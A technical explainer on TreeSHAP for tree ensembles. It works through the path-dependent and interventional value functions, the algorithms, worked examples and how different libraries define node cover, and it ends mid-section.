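# Path-dependent and interventional TreeSHAP: speed and faithfulness to the model

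## Shapley values for tree models and the problem of absent features

TreeSHAP explains single predictions of models made of decision trees. For a prediction such as a patient's estimated risk of death, it assigns a number to each input feature (age, blood pressure, sex), and the numbers add up to the difference between this patient's prediction and an average one. These numbers are Shapley values, which come from a rule for dividing joint earnings that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced the first version of the method. The Shapley calculation repeatedly needs the model's output with some features unknown, which a tree does not provide, so TreeSHAP now has two settings. The path-dependent setting supplies this output using counts stored in the tree during training,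 while the interventional setting uses values from other rows of data.

### Trees, ensembles and additive attributions

A decision tree sends an input through a sequence of splits. Each split compares one feature with a threshold to determine which of two branches the input follows. The sequence ends at a leaf, a node with no further split, and the number stored there is the tree's output. A tree therefore divides the space of possible inputs into boxes and gives the same output for every input in a box. Trained trees usually also store each node's cover, which is the count or weighted count of training rows that reached it.

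A single small tree is easy to read, but most tree models used in practice are ensembles, which combine the outputs of many trees. A random forest averages trees grown on different samples of the data, while gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. Up to scaling, either kind is a sum of trees, f = g₁ + … + g_t. For classifiers the sum is normally a log-odds score, so the attributions are in log-odds too. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2020), in *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*, ran timing tests on models of 1,000 trees, which are too large to understand by reading their decision paths.

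An additive attribution replaces that printout with one number per feature for a single input, the explained row. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) sets the prediction for that row equal to a base value φ₀, which is the output with no feature known, plus the attributions φ₁, …, φₙ of the n features. In an example from Lundberg, Erion and Lee, a tree predicts a disease risk of 80 for people who have both a fever and a cough and roughly 0 for everyone else, and the average prediction is 20. For a person with both symptoms, the prediction is 60 points above the average, and an additive attribution has to divide those points between fever and cough. Additivity alone allows any division that sums to 60, such as 60 and 0 or 10 and 50.

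### The Shapley formula

Shapley's rule picks out one division. Let N be the set of all n features. A coalition S is any subset of them whose values count as known; all other features are absent. A value function v gives each coalition a number v(S), which stands for the model's output when only the features in S are known. The attribution of feature i is then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

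The bracket is the change in v when feature i joins the coalition S. The fraction is the share of all n! orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. The Shapley value of a feature is therefore its average effect on v when the features are added one at a time in random order, as Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) also state in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*.

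With two features there are only two orderings, and the formula shrinks to

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\bigr]$$

$$\phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{2\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})\bigr]$$

In the fever and cough example, each of the four combinations of symptoms has the same number of rows. With neither symptom known, v is 20. With only one known, v is 40, because half of the people with a given symptom also have the other. With both known, v is 80. The first symptom added therefore raises v by 20 and the second raises it by 40, whichever order they come in, so each symptom's Shapley value is the average, 30.

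Subtracting the second formula from the first gives φ₁ − φ₂ = v({1}) − v({2}). So in a two-feature model, the ranking of the features depends entirely on the value of v when one of them is absent.

Three properties of the rule matter for trees. Efficiency means that the attributions sum to v(N) − v(∅). The successive changes in v add up to this difference in any single ordering, and averaging over orderings preserves the total. The null-player property means that a feature gets zero if it never changes the value of any coalition it joins. Linearity means that the attributions for a sum of two value functions are the sums of the separate attributions. This holds because φᵢ is a weighted sum of values of v.

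If the value function of an ensemble is the sum of the value functions of its trees, linearity lets an algorithm compute the ensemble's exact Shapley values by computing them for each tree and adding them up. This condition holds when v is an expectation of the model's output, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, and it holds by definition in the path-dependent setting. It fails for a nonlinear transformation of the sum, such as the conversion of log-odds into a probability. The null-player property reduces the computation further. Filom and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* that a tree in an ensemble often splits on only a fraction of the available features, and that in both TreeSHAP settings the other features receive nothing from that tree.

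Shapley proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, linearity, the null-player property and symmetry (equal credit for features that contribute equally to every coalition). People often cite this uniqueness in favour of Shapley-based explanations, but it is easy to read too much into it, because the theorem concerns the game v. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) warn in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that axioms about the game differ from axioms about the model. For example, a feature whose value never changes the model's output gets zero only if the chosen v makes it a null player. Two people who choose different v can therefore compute Shapley values for the same prediction, satisfy every axiom, and get different numbers.

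### Why a tree needs a value function

The formula takes v as given, but a trained model directly supplies only v(N), the prediction f(x) with every feature known. The model needs a complete row, so it doesn't define v for smaller coalitions. If blood pressure is absent, for example, a tree that splits on it has no value to compare with the threshold. Gradient-boosting libraries have rules for blank entries, but those rules are for data that arrived incomplete, whereas the Shapley calculation has to hide values that are present.

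The most literal solution is to train a new model for every coalition, leaving out the absent features each time. Lundberg and Lee describe an older method of this kind, Shapley regression values. With n features, it requires up to 2ⁿ models. The mortality model of Lundberg, Erion and colleagues has 79 features, which makes about 6 × 10²³ coalitions. Chen and colleagues also object that the retrained models may have little to do with the model being explained.

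A faster solution is to replace each absent value with a fixed one, such as zero. Chen and colleagues show how arbitrary this can be with a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. A man's gender gets an attribution of 0 if the data code men as 0 and −10 if they code men as 1, although the person and the model's predictions are the same. For reasons like this, most methods average over many possible values of the absent features, which leaves the choice of which values to use and how to weight them. In the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write that the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution.

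Three value functions matter for TreeSHAP. In what follows, x is the row being explained, x_S is its known values, and X is a random row of data.

- The conditional value is E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], the expected output of the model given the known feature values. If weight is known and body mass index is absent, only values of body mass index that are plausible at that weight count.
- The interventional value fixes the known features at x_S and averages the model's output over the values that the absent features take in the background data, whether or not those values go together with x_S.
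- The path-dependent value comes from a walk through the tree. At a split on a known feature the walk follows the explained row, and at a split on an absent feature it takes both branches and averages them by cover.

Researchers still disagree about whether the conditional or the interventional value is the better target. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) develops confidence intervals for the conditional value but describes the choice as unsettled.

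### The names in use

The literature has several names for each of these, and some of them are misleading. "Observational" is a synonym of conditional, and Sundararajan and Najmi call the resulting attributions "Conditional Expectations Shapley", or CES. "Marginal" is a synonym of interventional. Chen and colleagues prefer "marginal" because the intervention changes the model's inputs, not the things those inputs measure. For example, setting a blood pressure entry to 120 does not change the patient's blood pressure. The notation do(X_S = x_S), borrowed from causal inference, also denotes this intervention on the inputs.

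Interventional TreeSHAP is also called "Background SHAP", as in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025). An older name is "Independent Tree SHAP", from *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), the preprint of the 2020 paper by Lundberg, Erion and colleagues. "Independent" means that the method draws absent features without regard to the known ones. It does not mean that the features in the data are independent, and usually they are not.

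The path-dependent value causes the most confusion. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) accurately describes it as "cover-based". *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) gives TreeSHAP its own category, "tree distribution", which also seems fair. But *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) uses the term "Conditional TreeSHAP", and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) introduces the observational and interventional values and then says that TreeSHAP offers both. A reader of either could reasonably conclude that the path-dependent setting returns the conditional value. Chen and colleagues more cautiously class it as a biased estimate of that value.

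### Two trees with the same output

A small example lets the reader check such descriptions by hand. It has 100 training rows and two features, X1 and X2, each 0 or 1. The values are (0,0) in 40 rows, (1,1) in 40, (1,0) in 10 and (0,1) in 10. The model outputs 10 when both features are 1, and 0 otherwise.

At least two trees compute this function. Tree A splits on X1 first, then on X2 only if X1 is 1. Tree B swaps the two features. Their nodes and row counts are as follows.

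| Position in the tree | Tree A | Rows | Tree B | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | split on X1 | 100 | split on X2 | 100 |
| First feature is 0 | leaf, output 0 | 50 | leaf, output 0 | 50 |
| First feature is 1 | split on X2 | 50 | split on X1 | 50 |
| First is 1, second is 0 | leaf, output 0 | 10 | leaf, output 0 | 10 |
| First is 1, second is 1 | leaf, output 10 | 40 | leaf, output 10 | 40 |

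The counts match line by line but refer to different rows. The leaf with 10 rows holds the (1,0) rows in Tree A and the (0,1) rows in Tree B. The upper leaf with 50 rows holds all rows with X1 = 0 in Tree A and all rows with X2 = 0 in Tree B.

Filom and colleagues compare two trees in the same way, and so does *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024), which uses 2,500 rows spread unevenly over four combinations of two features. The comparison is useful because the two trees agree on every possible input, so any difference between their attributions must come from how the trees are built.

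The row to explain is (1,1), for which both trees output 10. The average output over the training rows is 4, since 40 of the 100 rows get a 10. If the training rows also serve as background data, all three value functions give v(∅) = 4 and v({1,2}) = 10, which leaves 6 to divide between the features. The functions can differ on v({1}) and v({2}) because X1 and X2 are correlated. To compute v({1}), where X1 = 1 is known and X2 is absent, the output of 10 has to be weighted by some proportion. X2 is 1 in 40 of the 50 rows with X1 = 1, or 80%, but in only 50 of all 100 rows, or 50%. The weight could be either of these proportions or some other. In the fever and cough example, the two proportions were equal, so this choice did not arise.

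The path-dependent setting takes its proportions from the tree, so the user does not have to supply a background dataset, which Lundberg, Erion and colleagues call convenient. Their algorithm also avoids enumerating coalitions, so it runs in polynomial time, while the direct calculation takes exponential time. However, they describe the result inconsistently. The 2018 paper presents the cover-weighted walk as an estimate of the conditional value E[f(x) | x_S], while the 2020 paper presents the same walk as an estimate of the interventional value E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]. These quantities differ when the data are correlated.

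## How the path-dependent setting uses cover

*Explainable AI for Trees* gives a short recursive procedure, EXPVALUE (Algorithm 1), that computes the path-dependent value v(S) for one coalition S at a time. The longer Algorithm 2 computes the Shapley values without running EXPVALUE on every coalition.

### The recursion line by line

EXPVALUE takes the explained row x, a coalition S and a description of the tree. For each node j that splits, the description gives the left child a_j, the right child b_j, the feature d_j that the split tests and the threshold t_j. A leaf has an output c_j instead. Every node, leaf or not, also has a cover r_j. The function G(j) returns the value of the part of the tree that begins at node j:

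$$G(j)=\begin{cases}c_j & \text{if } j \text{ is a leaf}\\[2pt] G(a_j) & \text{if } d_j\in S \text{ and } x_{d_j}\le t_j\\[2pt] G(b_j) & \text{if } d_j\in S \text{ and } x_{d_j}>t_j\\[2pt] \dfrac{r_{a_j}G(a_j)+r_{b_j}G(b_j)}{r_j} & \text{if } d_j\notin S\end{cases}$$

The first line ends the recursion at a leaf. The next two follow the explained row at a split on a known feature, and the last averages the two branches at a split on an absent feature. Each branch's weight is its share of the parent's cover, so the weights add up to 1. The path-dependent value v(S) is G at the root.

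Only the last line uses the training data, and only as a ratio of two covers. Mitchell et al. (2022) describe that line in *GPUTreeShap* as a coin toss whose odds are the proportions of weighted training rows that went left and right. They also note that C4.5, a decision-tree learner from 1993, handles missing values the same way.

The calculation for Tree A is small enough to do by hand. The tree splits on X1 first, and on X2 only if X1 is 1. The explained row is again (1,1).

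- With nothing known, the X2 split averages to (10·0 + 40·10)/50 = 8, and the root averages that with the output of 0 on the X1 = 0 side: (50·0 + 50·8)/100. So v(∅) = 4.
- With X1 known, the recursion goes straight to the X2 split and averages there. So v({1}) = 8.
- With X2 known, the root still averages, but on the X1 = 1 side the recursion now follows the row to the output of 10. That makes (50·0 + 50·10)/100, so v({2}) = 5.
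- With both known, v({1,2}) = 10.

The two-feature Shapley formula then gives

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(8-4)+\tfrac12(10-5)=4.5,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(5-4)+\tfrac12(10-8)=1.5$$

These add up to 6, as they should. X1 gets three times as much as X2, although the two features play the same role in the model's predictions and in the 100 rows. The split is uneven because X1 is at the root, and Tree B reverses the split. The Saabas method, an older heuristic, uses the same cover-weighted averages but adds features only in the order they appear on the decision path, so in Tree A it would give 8 − 4 = 4 to X1 and 10 − 8 = 2 to X2.

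### The same value as a sum over leaves

The 2018 version of Algorithm 1, by Lundberg and colleagues, does the same calculation from the top down. It starts at the root with a weight of 1. A split on a known feature passes the whole weight to one child, and a split on an absent feature divides it between both children according to cover. When the weight arrives at a leaf, it multiplies the leaf's output. Written out, this is

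$$v(S)=\sum_{\ell\ \text{reachable}}c_\ell\prod_{\substack{\text{splits on the path to }\ell\\ \text{on absent features}}}\frac{r_{\text{child}}}{r_{\text{parent}}}$$

A leaf is reachable if the explained row passes every test on a known feature on the path to it. The weights in Tree A are as follows.

| Leaf | Output | Nothing known | X1 known | X2 known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
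| X1 = 1, X2 = 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = 1, X2 = 1 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each column adds up to 1, so v(S) is always a weighted average of leaf outputs. In the first column, the ratios along a path cancel, leaving the leaf's cover divided by the root's. A tree's base value is therefore the average of its leaf outputs, weighted by leaf cover. The documentation of shapiq, a Python package for Shapley values and interactions, defines its "empty prediction" the same way.

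*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) also factorises the leaf form. It starts with a leaf's contribution when no features are known and multiplies it by one factor for each known feature. The factor is 1 divided by the cover ratio, which cancels the ratio, if the row passes all the path's tests on that feature, and 0 if it fails any of them. For the only leaf in Tree A with a non-zero output, the starting contribution is 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4. Knowing X1 multiplies this by 2 and knowing X2 multiplies it by 1.25, which reproduces the values 8 (X1 known), 5 (X2 known) and 10 (both known).

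A feature that is not on the path to a leaf has a factor of 1, so it is a null player for that leaf. Because Shapley values are linear, an algorithm can handle each leaf separately and add up the results. At each leaf it only has to consider the features on that leaf's path, which reduces the computation.

### All coalitions in one traversal

Running EXPVALUE on every coalition takes time proportional to TL2^M, where T is the number of trees, L is the largest number of leaves in a tree and M is the number of features. The preprint includes a further factor of M for computing all M attributions. Algorithm 2 computes the same values in one pass through each tree.

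Consider one leaf with output c and d different features on its path. For each of these features, the algorithm needs two fractions. The zero fraction z is the share of the weight that continues towards the leaf when the feature is absent, which is the cover ratio. The one fraction o is the share that continues when the feature is known, which is 1 if the row passes the tests on that feature and 0 if it fails. Making feature i known replaces z_i by o_i and leaves the other fractions alone. The leaf's contribution to the attribution of feature i is therefore

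$$c\,(o_i-z_i)\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\frac{k!\,(d-k-1)!}{d!}\,E_k$$

where E_k covers all coalitions of k features chosen from the other d − 1 on the path. For each such coalition, multiply the one fractions of its members by the zero fractions of the features left out. E_k is the sum of these products.

The calculation keeps coalition sizes separate because the factorials in the Shapley weights depend on size. A single running total down the tree would be simpler, but nobody could recover the sizes from it to apply the right weights. Suppose that a tree outputs 8 when three features are all 1 and 0 otherwise, and that half of the cover goes each way at every split. For a row with all three features at 1, the prediction is 8 and the base value is 1, which leaves 7 to divide. For each feature, E₀ = 0.25, E₁ = 1 and E₂ = 1, and the Shapley weights are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3. The formula gives each feature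 2⅓, for a total of 7. With only the total of 2.25, the natural choice is to weight all four coalitions equally, which gives each feature 2.25, for a total of 6.75. Equal weighting produces a different quantity, the Banzhaf value, and the features' Banzhaf values generally do not add up to the prediction minus the base value.

Coalitions of the same size have the same Shapley weight, so the algorithm can keep one total for each size. For a path with 16 features, it keeps 17 totals instead of one for each of the 65,536 coalitions.

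EXTEND updates these numbers on the way down the tree. When the path meets a new feature, EXTEND continues each existing coalition in two ways. Without the new feature, the coalition keeps its size and its weight is multiplied by z. With it, the coalition grows by one and its weight is multiplied by o. EXTEND does this for all coalition sizes at once and rescales the Shapley weights, which change as the path gets longer.

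At a leaf, the list covers every feature on the path, but the formula for a feature's attribution uses only coalitions of the other features. UNWIND therefore reverses EXTEND for one feature. The feature can be at any position on the path because the order in which features enter the list doesn't affect the result. For each feature, the algorithm starts from the complete list, unwinds that feature, adds up what remains, and multiplies the sum by (o − z) and by the leaf's output. Rebuilding the list without each feature would give the same answer, but would increase the running time by another factor of the depth.

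The calculation for the leaf of Tree A with output 10 starts with a list containing a single weight of 1, for the empty coalition.

| Step | Size 0 | Size 1 | Size 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXTEND with X1 (z = 0.5, o = 1) | 0.25 | 0.5 | | |
| EXTEND with X2 (z = 0.8, o = 1) | 0.133 | 0.217 | 0.333 | |
| UNWIND X1 from the full list | 0.4 | 0.5 | | 0.9 |
| UNWIND X2 from the full list | 0.25 | 0.5 | | 0.75 |

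X1 receives 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) × 10 = 4.5, and X2 receives 0.75 × (1 − 0.8) × 10 = 1.5. The other two leaves have output 0, so they contribute nothing.

Leaves that the row never reaches can still affect its attributions. If the X1 = 0 leaf had an output of 2, its contribution to X1 would be 2 × (0 − 0.5) = −1, and the attribution of X1 would drop to 3.5. The contribution is negative because X1 = 1 rules out that leaf, whose output was part of the base value.

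The preprint's version of EXTEND gives incorrect weights if implemented as printed, because the rescaling divides by the length of the list before the new entry is added. At the first split of Tree A, this would give the empty coalition a weight of 0 instead of the 0.25 in the table. The pseudocode in Mitchell et al. divides by the length after the new entry is added, which gives the correct values.

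### When a path tests the same feature twice

Paths in deep trees often test the same feature more than once. For example, a path might test whether age is above 40 and, further down, whether it is above 60. One of the benchmark models used by Wettenstein and colleagues, a set of trees for California house prices, reaches a depth of 20, but no path has more than 8 different features.

If the list had two entries for age, the algorithm would treat them as two players and wrongly give weight to coalitions in which age is known at the first split and absent at the second. To prevent this, Algorithm 2 checks for an earlier entry for the same feature before it extends the list. If it finds one, it unwinds that entry and adds a new one, whose zero fraction is the product of the old zero fraction and the new cover ratio. For example, if half of the cover goes to the branch above 40 and 30% of that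 half goes on to the branch above 60, the merged zero fraction is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The merged one fraction is 1 only if the row passes both tests.

Mitchell et al. do the same thing geometrically. A path from root to leaf defines a box in the input space, and all the tests on one feature along that path reduce to a lower and an upper bound on that feature. Their GPU version merges repeated tests into these ranges before computing SHAP values.

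### The cost, and what "exact" refers to

EXTEND and UNWIND each loop over the list once, and the list is never longer than the tree's depth D, apart from a placeholder at the start. An internal node needs a fixed number of these loops, so it takes on the order of D steps. A leaf needs one UNWIND for every feature on its path, so it takes on the order of D² steps. With L leaves per tree and T trees, the total running time is O(TLD²). For balanced trees, D is about log L, so the running time becomes O(TL log² L). The number of features M no longer appears in the exponent and affects only the memory requirement, which is O(D² + M).

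Algorithm 2 accounts for only part of the improvement over 2^M. Much of it comes from the leaf form, since a leaf at depth 6 has at most 6 features on its path, and so at most 64 coalitions to consider, however many features the dataset has. Enumerating the coalitions at each leaf would be feasible for shallow trees, but at depth 16 there would be up to 65,536 per leaf, while D² is 256. XGBoost, a widely used gradient-boosting library, has since switched to the algorithm of Wettenstein and colleagues, which computes the same path-dependent values in a different way, according to the release notes for XGBoost's *3.3.0 (Jun 17, 2026)*.

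The TreeSHAP papers call these results exact, which is true in the sense that the algorithm takes no random samples and so returns the same numbers every time, apart from rounding. *Explainable AI for Trees* reports that its open-source implementation matched brute-force enumeration on thousands of random models with fewer than 15 features. The preprint estimates that sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to get low-variance attributions for its kidney-disease data.

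But the brute-force check uses enumeration with EXPVALUE, so it confirms that Algorithm 2 gives the Shapley values of the cover-weighted game but does not test whether that game is the right one. The heading of Algorithm 1 is "Estimating E[f(x) | x_S]". TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values from this estimate, so any error in the estimate carries over to the attributions.

The error can be large even in Tree A. The 2018 paper describes a leaf's weight as the proportion of training rows that reach it, among those that match the known features. With X2 = 1 known, 40 of the 50 matching rows, or 80%, reach the leaf with output 10, but its weight is 50% because the ratio at the root includes rows with X2 = 0. Collecting more data of the same kind would not help, since the ratios would stay the same. In *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, Filom and colleagues formally define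 the cover-weighted game and find that in general it estimates neither the conditional nor the interventional value, even for very large datasets.

### What each library stores as cover

So far cover has been a row count. Filom and colleagues also use row counts in their formal definition, from which they derive that v(∅) is the model's mean output over the training set. Some software does not follow this definition, most importantly XGBoost.

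XGBoost fits each new tree using two numbers per training row, the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the row's current prediction. XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* calls these g and h, and the second derivative is also known as the hessian. For each node, XGBoost stores a field named sum_hess, which its source documentation describes as the "sum of hessian values, used to measure coverage of data". The library's TreeSHAP code takes its branch weights from this field.

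For squared error, the hessian is 1 for every row, so the sum is the row count. For logistic loss, the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes, the hessian is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model currently predicts for the row. A row at p = 0.5 adds 0.25 to the cover, and a row at p = 0.99 adds about 0.01. In *how is xgboost cover calculated*, a question on the programming forum Stack Overflow, the user dataShrimp was puzzled that the root of the first tree had a cover of 1628.25 when the training data had 6,513 rows. The cover was exactly a quarter of the row count because every row started at p = 0.5.

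In the first tree this makes no difference to TreeSHAP, because all rows have the same hessian and the common factor cancels in the ratios. From the second tree on, rows about which the model is already confident count for less than rows near p = 0.5, so the branch weights move away from the row proportions. Exact row counts can't be recovered from the stored covers, and the only way to get them is to send the training data through the tree again and count. Another forum user, Kingstat, asked how to convert cover into exact row counts in *number of observations in a node in xgboost* and got no reply.

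XGBoost's manuals do not make it clear that cover is a sum of hessians. The R manual describes cover as a "metric related to the number of observations", and the parameter list refers to the same sum as "instance weight". The second name makes sense because, as a participant in the forum thread *Justification for using sum of hessian for min_child_weight?* worked out, each boosting step amounts to a squared-error problem with the hessians as weights. If the model has no regularisation, averaging the leaf outputs with these weights gives the output that the tree would have had without any splits. The hessian is therefore a sensible weight for fitting a tree, but it is harder to defend as a measure of how common a kind of row is, which is what an average over absent features needs.

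LightGBM, another gradient-boosting library, stores both quantities for each node. *more detailed docs for trees_to_dataframe()* lists the sum of the hessians as "weight" and the number of training records as "count". TreeSHAP uses the count. The code in *Fix feature attributions for regression models and add Python bindings (#861)* computes a tree's expected value by weighting the two children by their data_count and dividing by the parent's data_count. This is the same calculation as the last line of EXPVALUE when every feature is absent.

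For scikit-learn models, the TreeSHAP code in the SHAP package takes cover from the field weighted_n_node_samples. This is the sum of the sample weights of the rows that reach a node, or the number of rows if there are no sample weights. For example, a scikit-learn tree in the SHAP documentation has a cover of 32,561 at the root and 17,800 and 14,761 at its two children. When the root's feature is absent, TreeSHAP therefore weights the two branches by 54.7% and 45.3%.

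CatBoost, a gradient-boosting library whose trees use the same split at every node of a level, stores a weight for each leaf. These weights are enough to compute the cover of any higher node, which is the sum over the leaves below it. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* describes the leaf weights as based on the training set. They are most likely sums of the rows' own weights, not of hessians. A user can check this with a logistic model that has one tree and no row weights. The leaf weights should add up to the number of rows, or to at most a quarter of it if they are hessians.

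| Library | What TreeSHAP uses as cover | Equal to the row count? |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | sum of hessians, multiplied by any row weights | for squared error without row weights |
| LightGBM | number of rows | yes |
| scikit-learn | sum of row weights | without row weights |
| CatBoost | leaf weights from training, probably sums of row weights | probably, without row weights |

An XGBoost classifier and a LightGBM classifier with the same splits and leaf outputs can therefore give different path-dependent attributions for the same row. Wettenstein and colleagues mention that the SHAP package calls XGBoost's own code for path-dependent values, so loading the XGBoost model into the package does not remove the difference.

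### Row weights, subsamples and the base value

We can see how much the choice of cover matters by changing the covers in Tree A and keeping its splits, its outputs and the explained row (1,1) the same.

In the first case, the user gives double weight to the 40 rows with both features at 1, as people do when such rows are rare or important. In scikit-learn, the cover of their leaf rises from 40 to 80 and the root's from 100 to 140. In the second, the library trains the tree on half of the rows, and the sample happens to contain 22 rows with both features at 1, 4 with only X1 at 1, and 24 with X1 at 0. In the third, Tree A is a later tree in an XGBoost classifier, and the earlier trees have brought the (1,1) rows to p = 0.9 and left all others at 0.5. Each (1,1) row then adds 0.09 to the cover, and every other row adds 0.25.

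| Cover | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row counts | 4.00 | 8.00 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 1.50 |
| Double weight on the (1,1) rows | 5.71 | 8.89 | 6.43 | 3.37 | 0.91 |
| One random half of the rows | 4.40 | 8.46 | 5.20 | 4.43 | 1.17 |
| Hessians, (1,1) rows at p = 0.9 | 1.94 | 5.90 | 3.28 | 5.34 | 2.72 |

The attributions in every line add up to 10 minus the base value, so checking their sum cannot show which cover the library used. With hessians, the base value is 1.94, less than half of the tree's mean output of 4 over the 100 rows, so the attributions sum to 8.06 instead of the 6 that row counts would give. The effect is larger when the earlier trees' predicted probabilities are closer to 0 or 1, and 0.9 is not extreme for a well-fitted classifier.

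In an ensemble, the base value is the sum of the trees' v(∅) values plus any constant from which boosting started. In an XGBoost classifier, each tree after the first weights its average by its own set of hessians, so the base value generally differs from the mean log-odds over the training data, although SHAP plots usually show it as an average prediction.

The libraries also differ in how they treat row weights. XGBoost and scikit-learn include them in the cover, but LightGBM uses a count that does not. In LightGBM, a row with a weight of 3 adds 1 to the cover, while three copies of the row would add 3, even though the training loss is the same either way. A user who reweights the data to correct for a skewed sample may well want the base value to reflect the correction, but the branch weights in LightGBM's path-dependent setting will not reflect it.

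Subsampling is less worrying than hessians or row weights. Many ensembles train each tree on a random part of the data, and the cover then normally describes only that part. In a scikit-learn random forest, which draws rows with replacement, each row counts as many times as it was drawn. Each tree's branch weights are a little off in a different direction, as in the third line of the table, and most of this should average out over hundreds of trees. The shifts from hessians and row weights can be in the same direction in tree after tree, so adding trees does not remove them.

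Some software takes the cover from the full training set instead of the subsamples. The documentation for the *Low-level Tree Interface* in skranger, a Python wrapper for the random forest package ranger, lists the same weighted node counts as scikit-learn. But skranger gets these counts by sending every training row through the finished trees, so a tree's covers include rows that had no influence on its splits.

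## How the interventional setting uses background data

The interventional setting runs the trained model on mixed rows, which combine the explained row's values for the known features with a background row's values for the absent ones. It uses only the tree's splits and leaf outputs, as an ordinary prediction does, and not cover. The user has to supply the background data, and the attributions depend on which rows the user chooses.

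### The value and its estimate

Write S̄ for the absent features and X for a random row from some population. The interventional value is

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Nobody has the whole population, so in practice an average over R background rows r⁽¹⁾, …, r⁽ᴿ⁾ takes the place of the expectation:

$$\hat v(S)=\frac1R\sum_{k=1}^{R}f\bigl(x_S,r^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

*On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* distinguishes the "marginal game", which averages the model's output over the whole population, from the "empirical marginal game", which averages it over the background rows. Interventional TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for the empirical marginal game. How close these are to the Shapley values of the marginal game depends on how many background rows there are and where they come from. The two games coincide if the user only wants a comparison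 with those rows, for example with everyone who applied for a loan last year.

The running example has 100 rows, all of which can serve as background data. With X1 = 1 known, the model receives X2 = 1 from 50 rows and outputs 10, and it receives X2 = 0 from the other 50 and outputs 0. So v({1}) = 5, and v({2}) = 5 for the same reason. With v(∅) = 4 and v({1,2}) = 10, the two-feature formula gives

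$$\phi_1=\phi_2=\tfrac12(5-4)+\tfrac12(10-5)=3$$

All the absent values in a mixed row come from the same background row, which preserves the correlations among the absent features and breaks only the link between known and absent features. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) contrast this with QII, an earlier method that draws each absent feature separately. In the running example, separate draws would produce (1,1) 25% of the time instead of 40%, and the base value would be 2.5 instead of 4.

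### Friedman's partial dependence function

The interventional value v(S) is older than SHAP. *Greedy function approximation* (Friedman, 2001), the paper that introduced gradient boosting machines, defined the same quantity as the partial dependence function and used it to plot how a model's output varies with one or two of its inputs. The function fixes the chosen inputs and averages the output over the marginal distribution of all the others, and its estimate is an average over the training rows. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* accordingly defines SHAP values as the Shapley values of partial dependence functions.

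Friedman also considered averaging over the conditional distribution, but objected that this would mix the model's dependence on the chosen inputs with associations between those inputs and the rest. If a model is the sum of a function of the chosen inputs and a function of the others, partial dependence recovers the first function up to a constant. The conditional average generally recovers it only when the two groups of inputs are independent.

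The same pages, published 17 years before TreeSHAP, also describe the cover-weighted walk. Friedman offers it as an easy way to compute partial dependence from a regression tree alone, so the path-dependent value began as a way to compute the interventional one. In Tree A the walk returns 8 for v({1}), while partial dependence, which averages over the data, is 5. Because the two can differ, *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* describes the walk as only a rough approximation.

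The connection also shows what a Shapley value adds to a partial dependence plot. In the running example, the plots for X1 and X2 would each show 5 at a feature value of 1, which is 1 above the base value. These main effects account for 2 of the 6 points between the base value and the prediction. The other 4 points are an interaction, which appears only when both features are 1. The Shapley value gives each feature its main effect and an equal share of each interaction it takes part in, so X1 gets 1 + 4/2 = 3. The plots therefore leave out the interaction, which accounts for most of the difference from the base value, and the attributions include it without separating it from the main effects.

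### One background row at a time

Computing the estimate directly would mean running the model R times for each of the 2ⁿ coalitions. The fast algorithm starts by changing the order of the averages. For a single background row r, the value function is simply the model's output on a mixed row, f(x_S, r_S̄). The estimate is the average of R such functions, and Shapley values are linear, so

$$\phi_i=\frac1R\sum_{k=1}^{R}\phi_i\bigl(x,r^{(k)}\bigr)$$

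where φᵢ(x, r) is the attribution of feature i when r is the only background row. Merrick and Taly prove the same for expectations over any distribution of reference rows. For each row r, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(r).

Independent Tree SHAP (Algorithm 3 in *Explainable AI for Trees*) computes these single-row attributions for one tree at a time. The preprint sketches why the algorithm works but does not prove it. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) gave the first detailed proof, which considers each leaf separately.

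Take the explained row x, a background row r and a leaf with output c. A mixed row reaches the leaf if it passes every test on the leaf's path. At each split on that path, one of four things happens:

- Both x and r go towards the leaf. Every mixed row does so too, and the split has no effect.
- Both turn away from it. No mixed row can reach the leaf, so the leaf contributes nothing.
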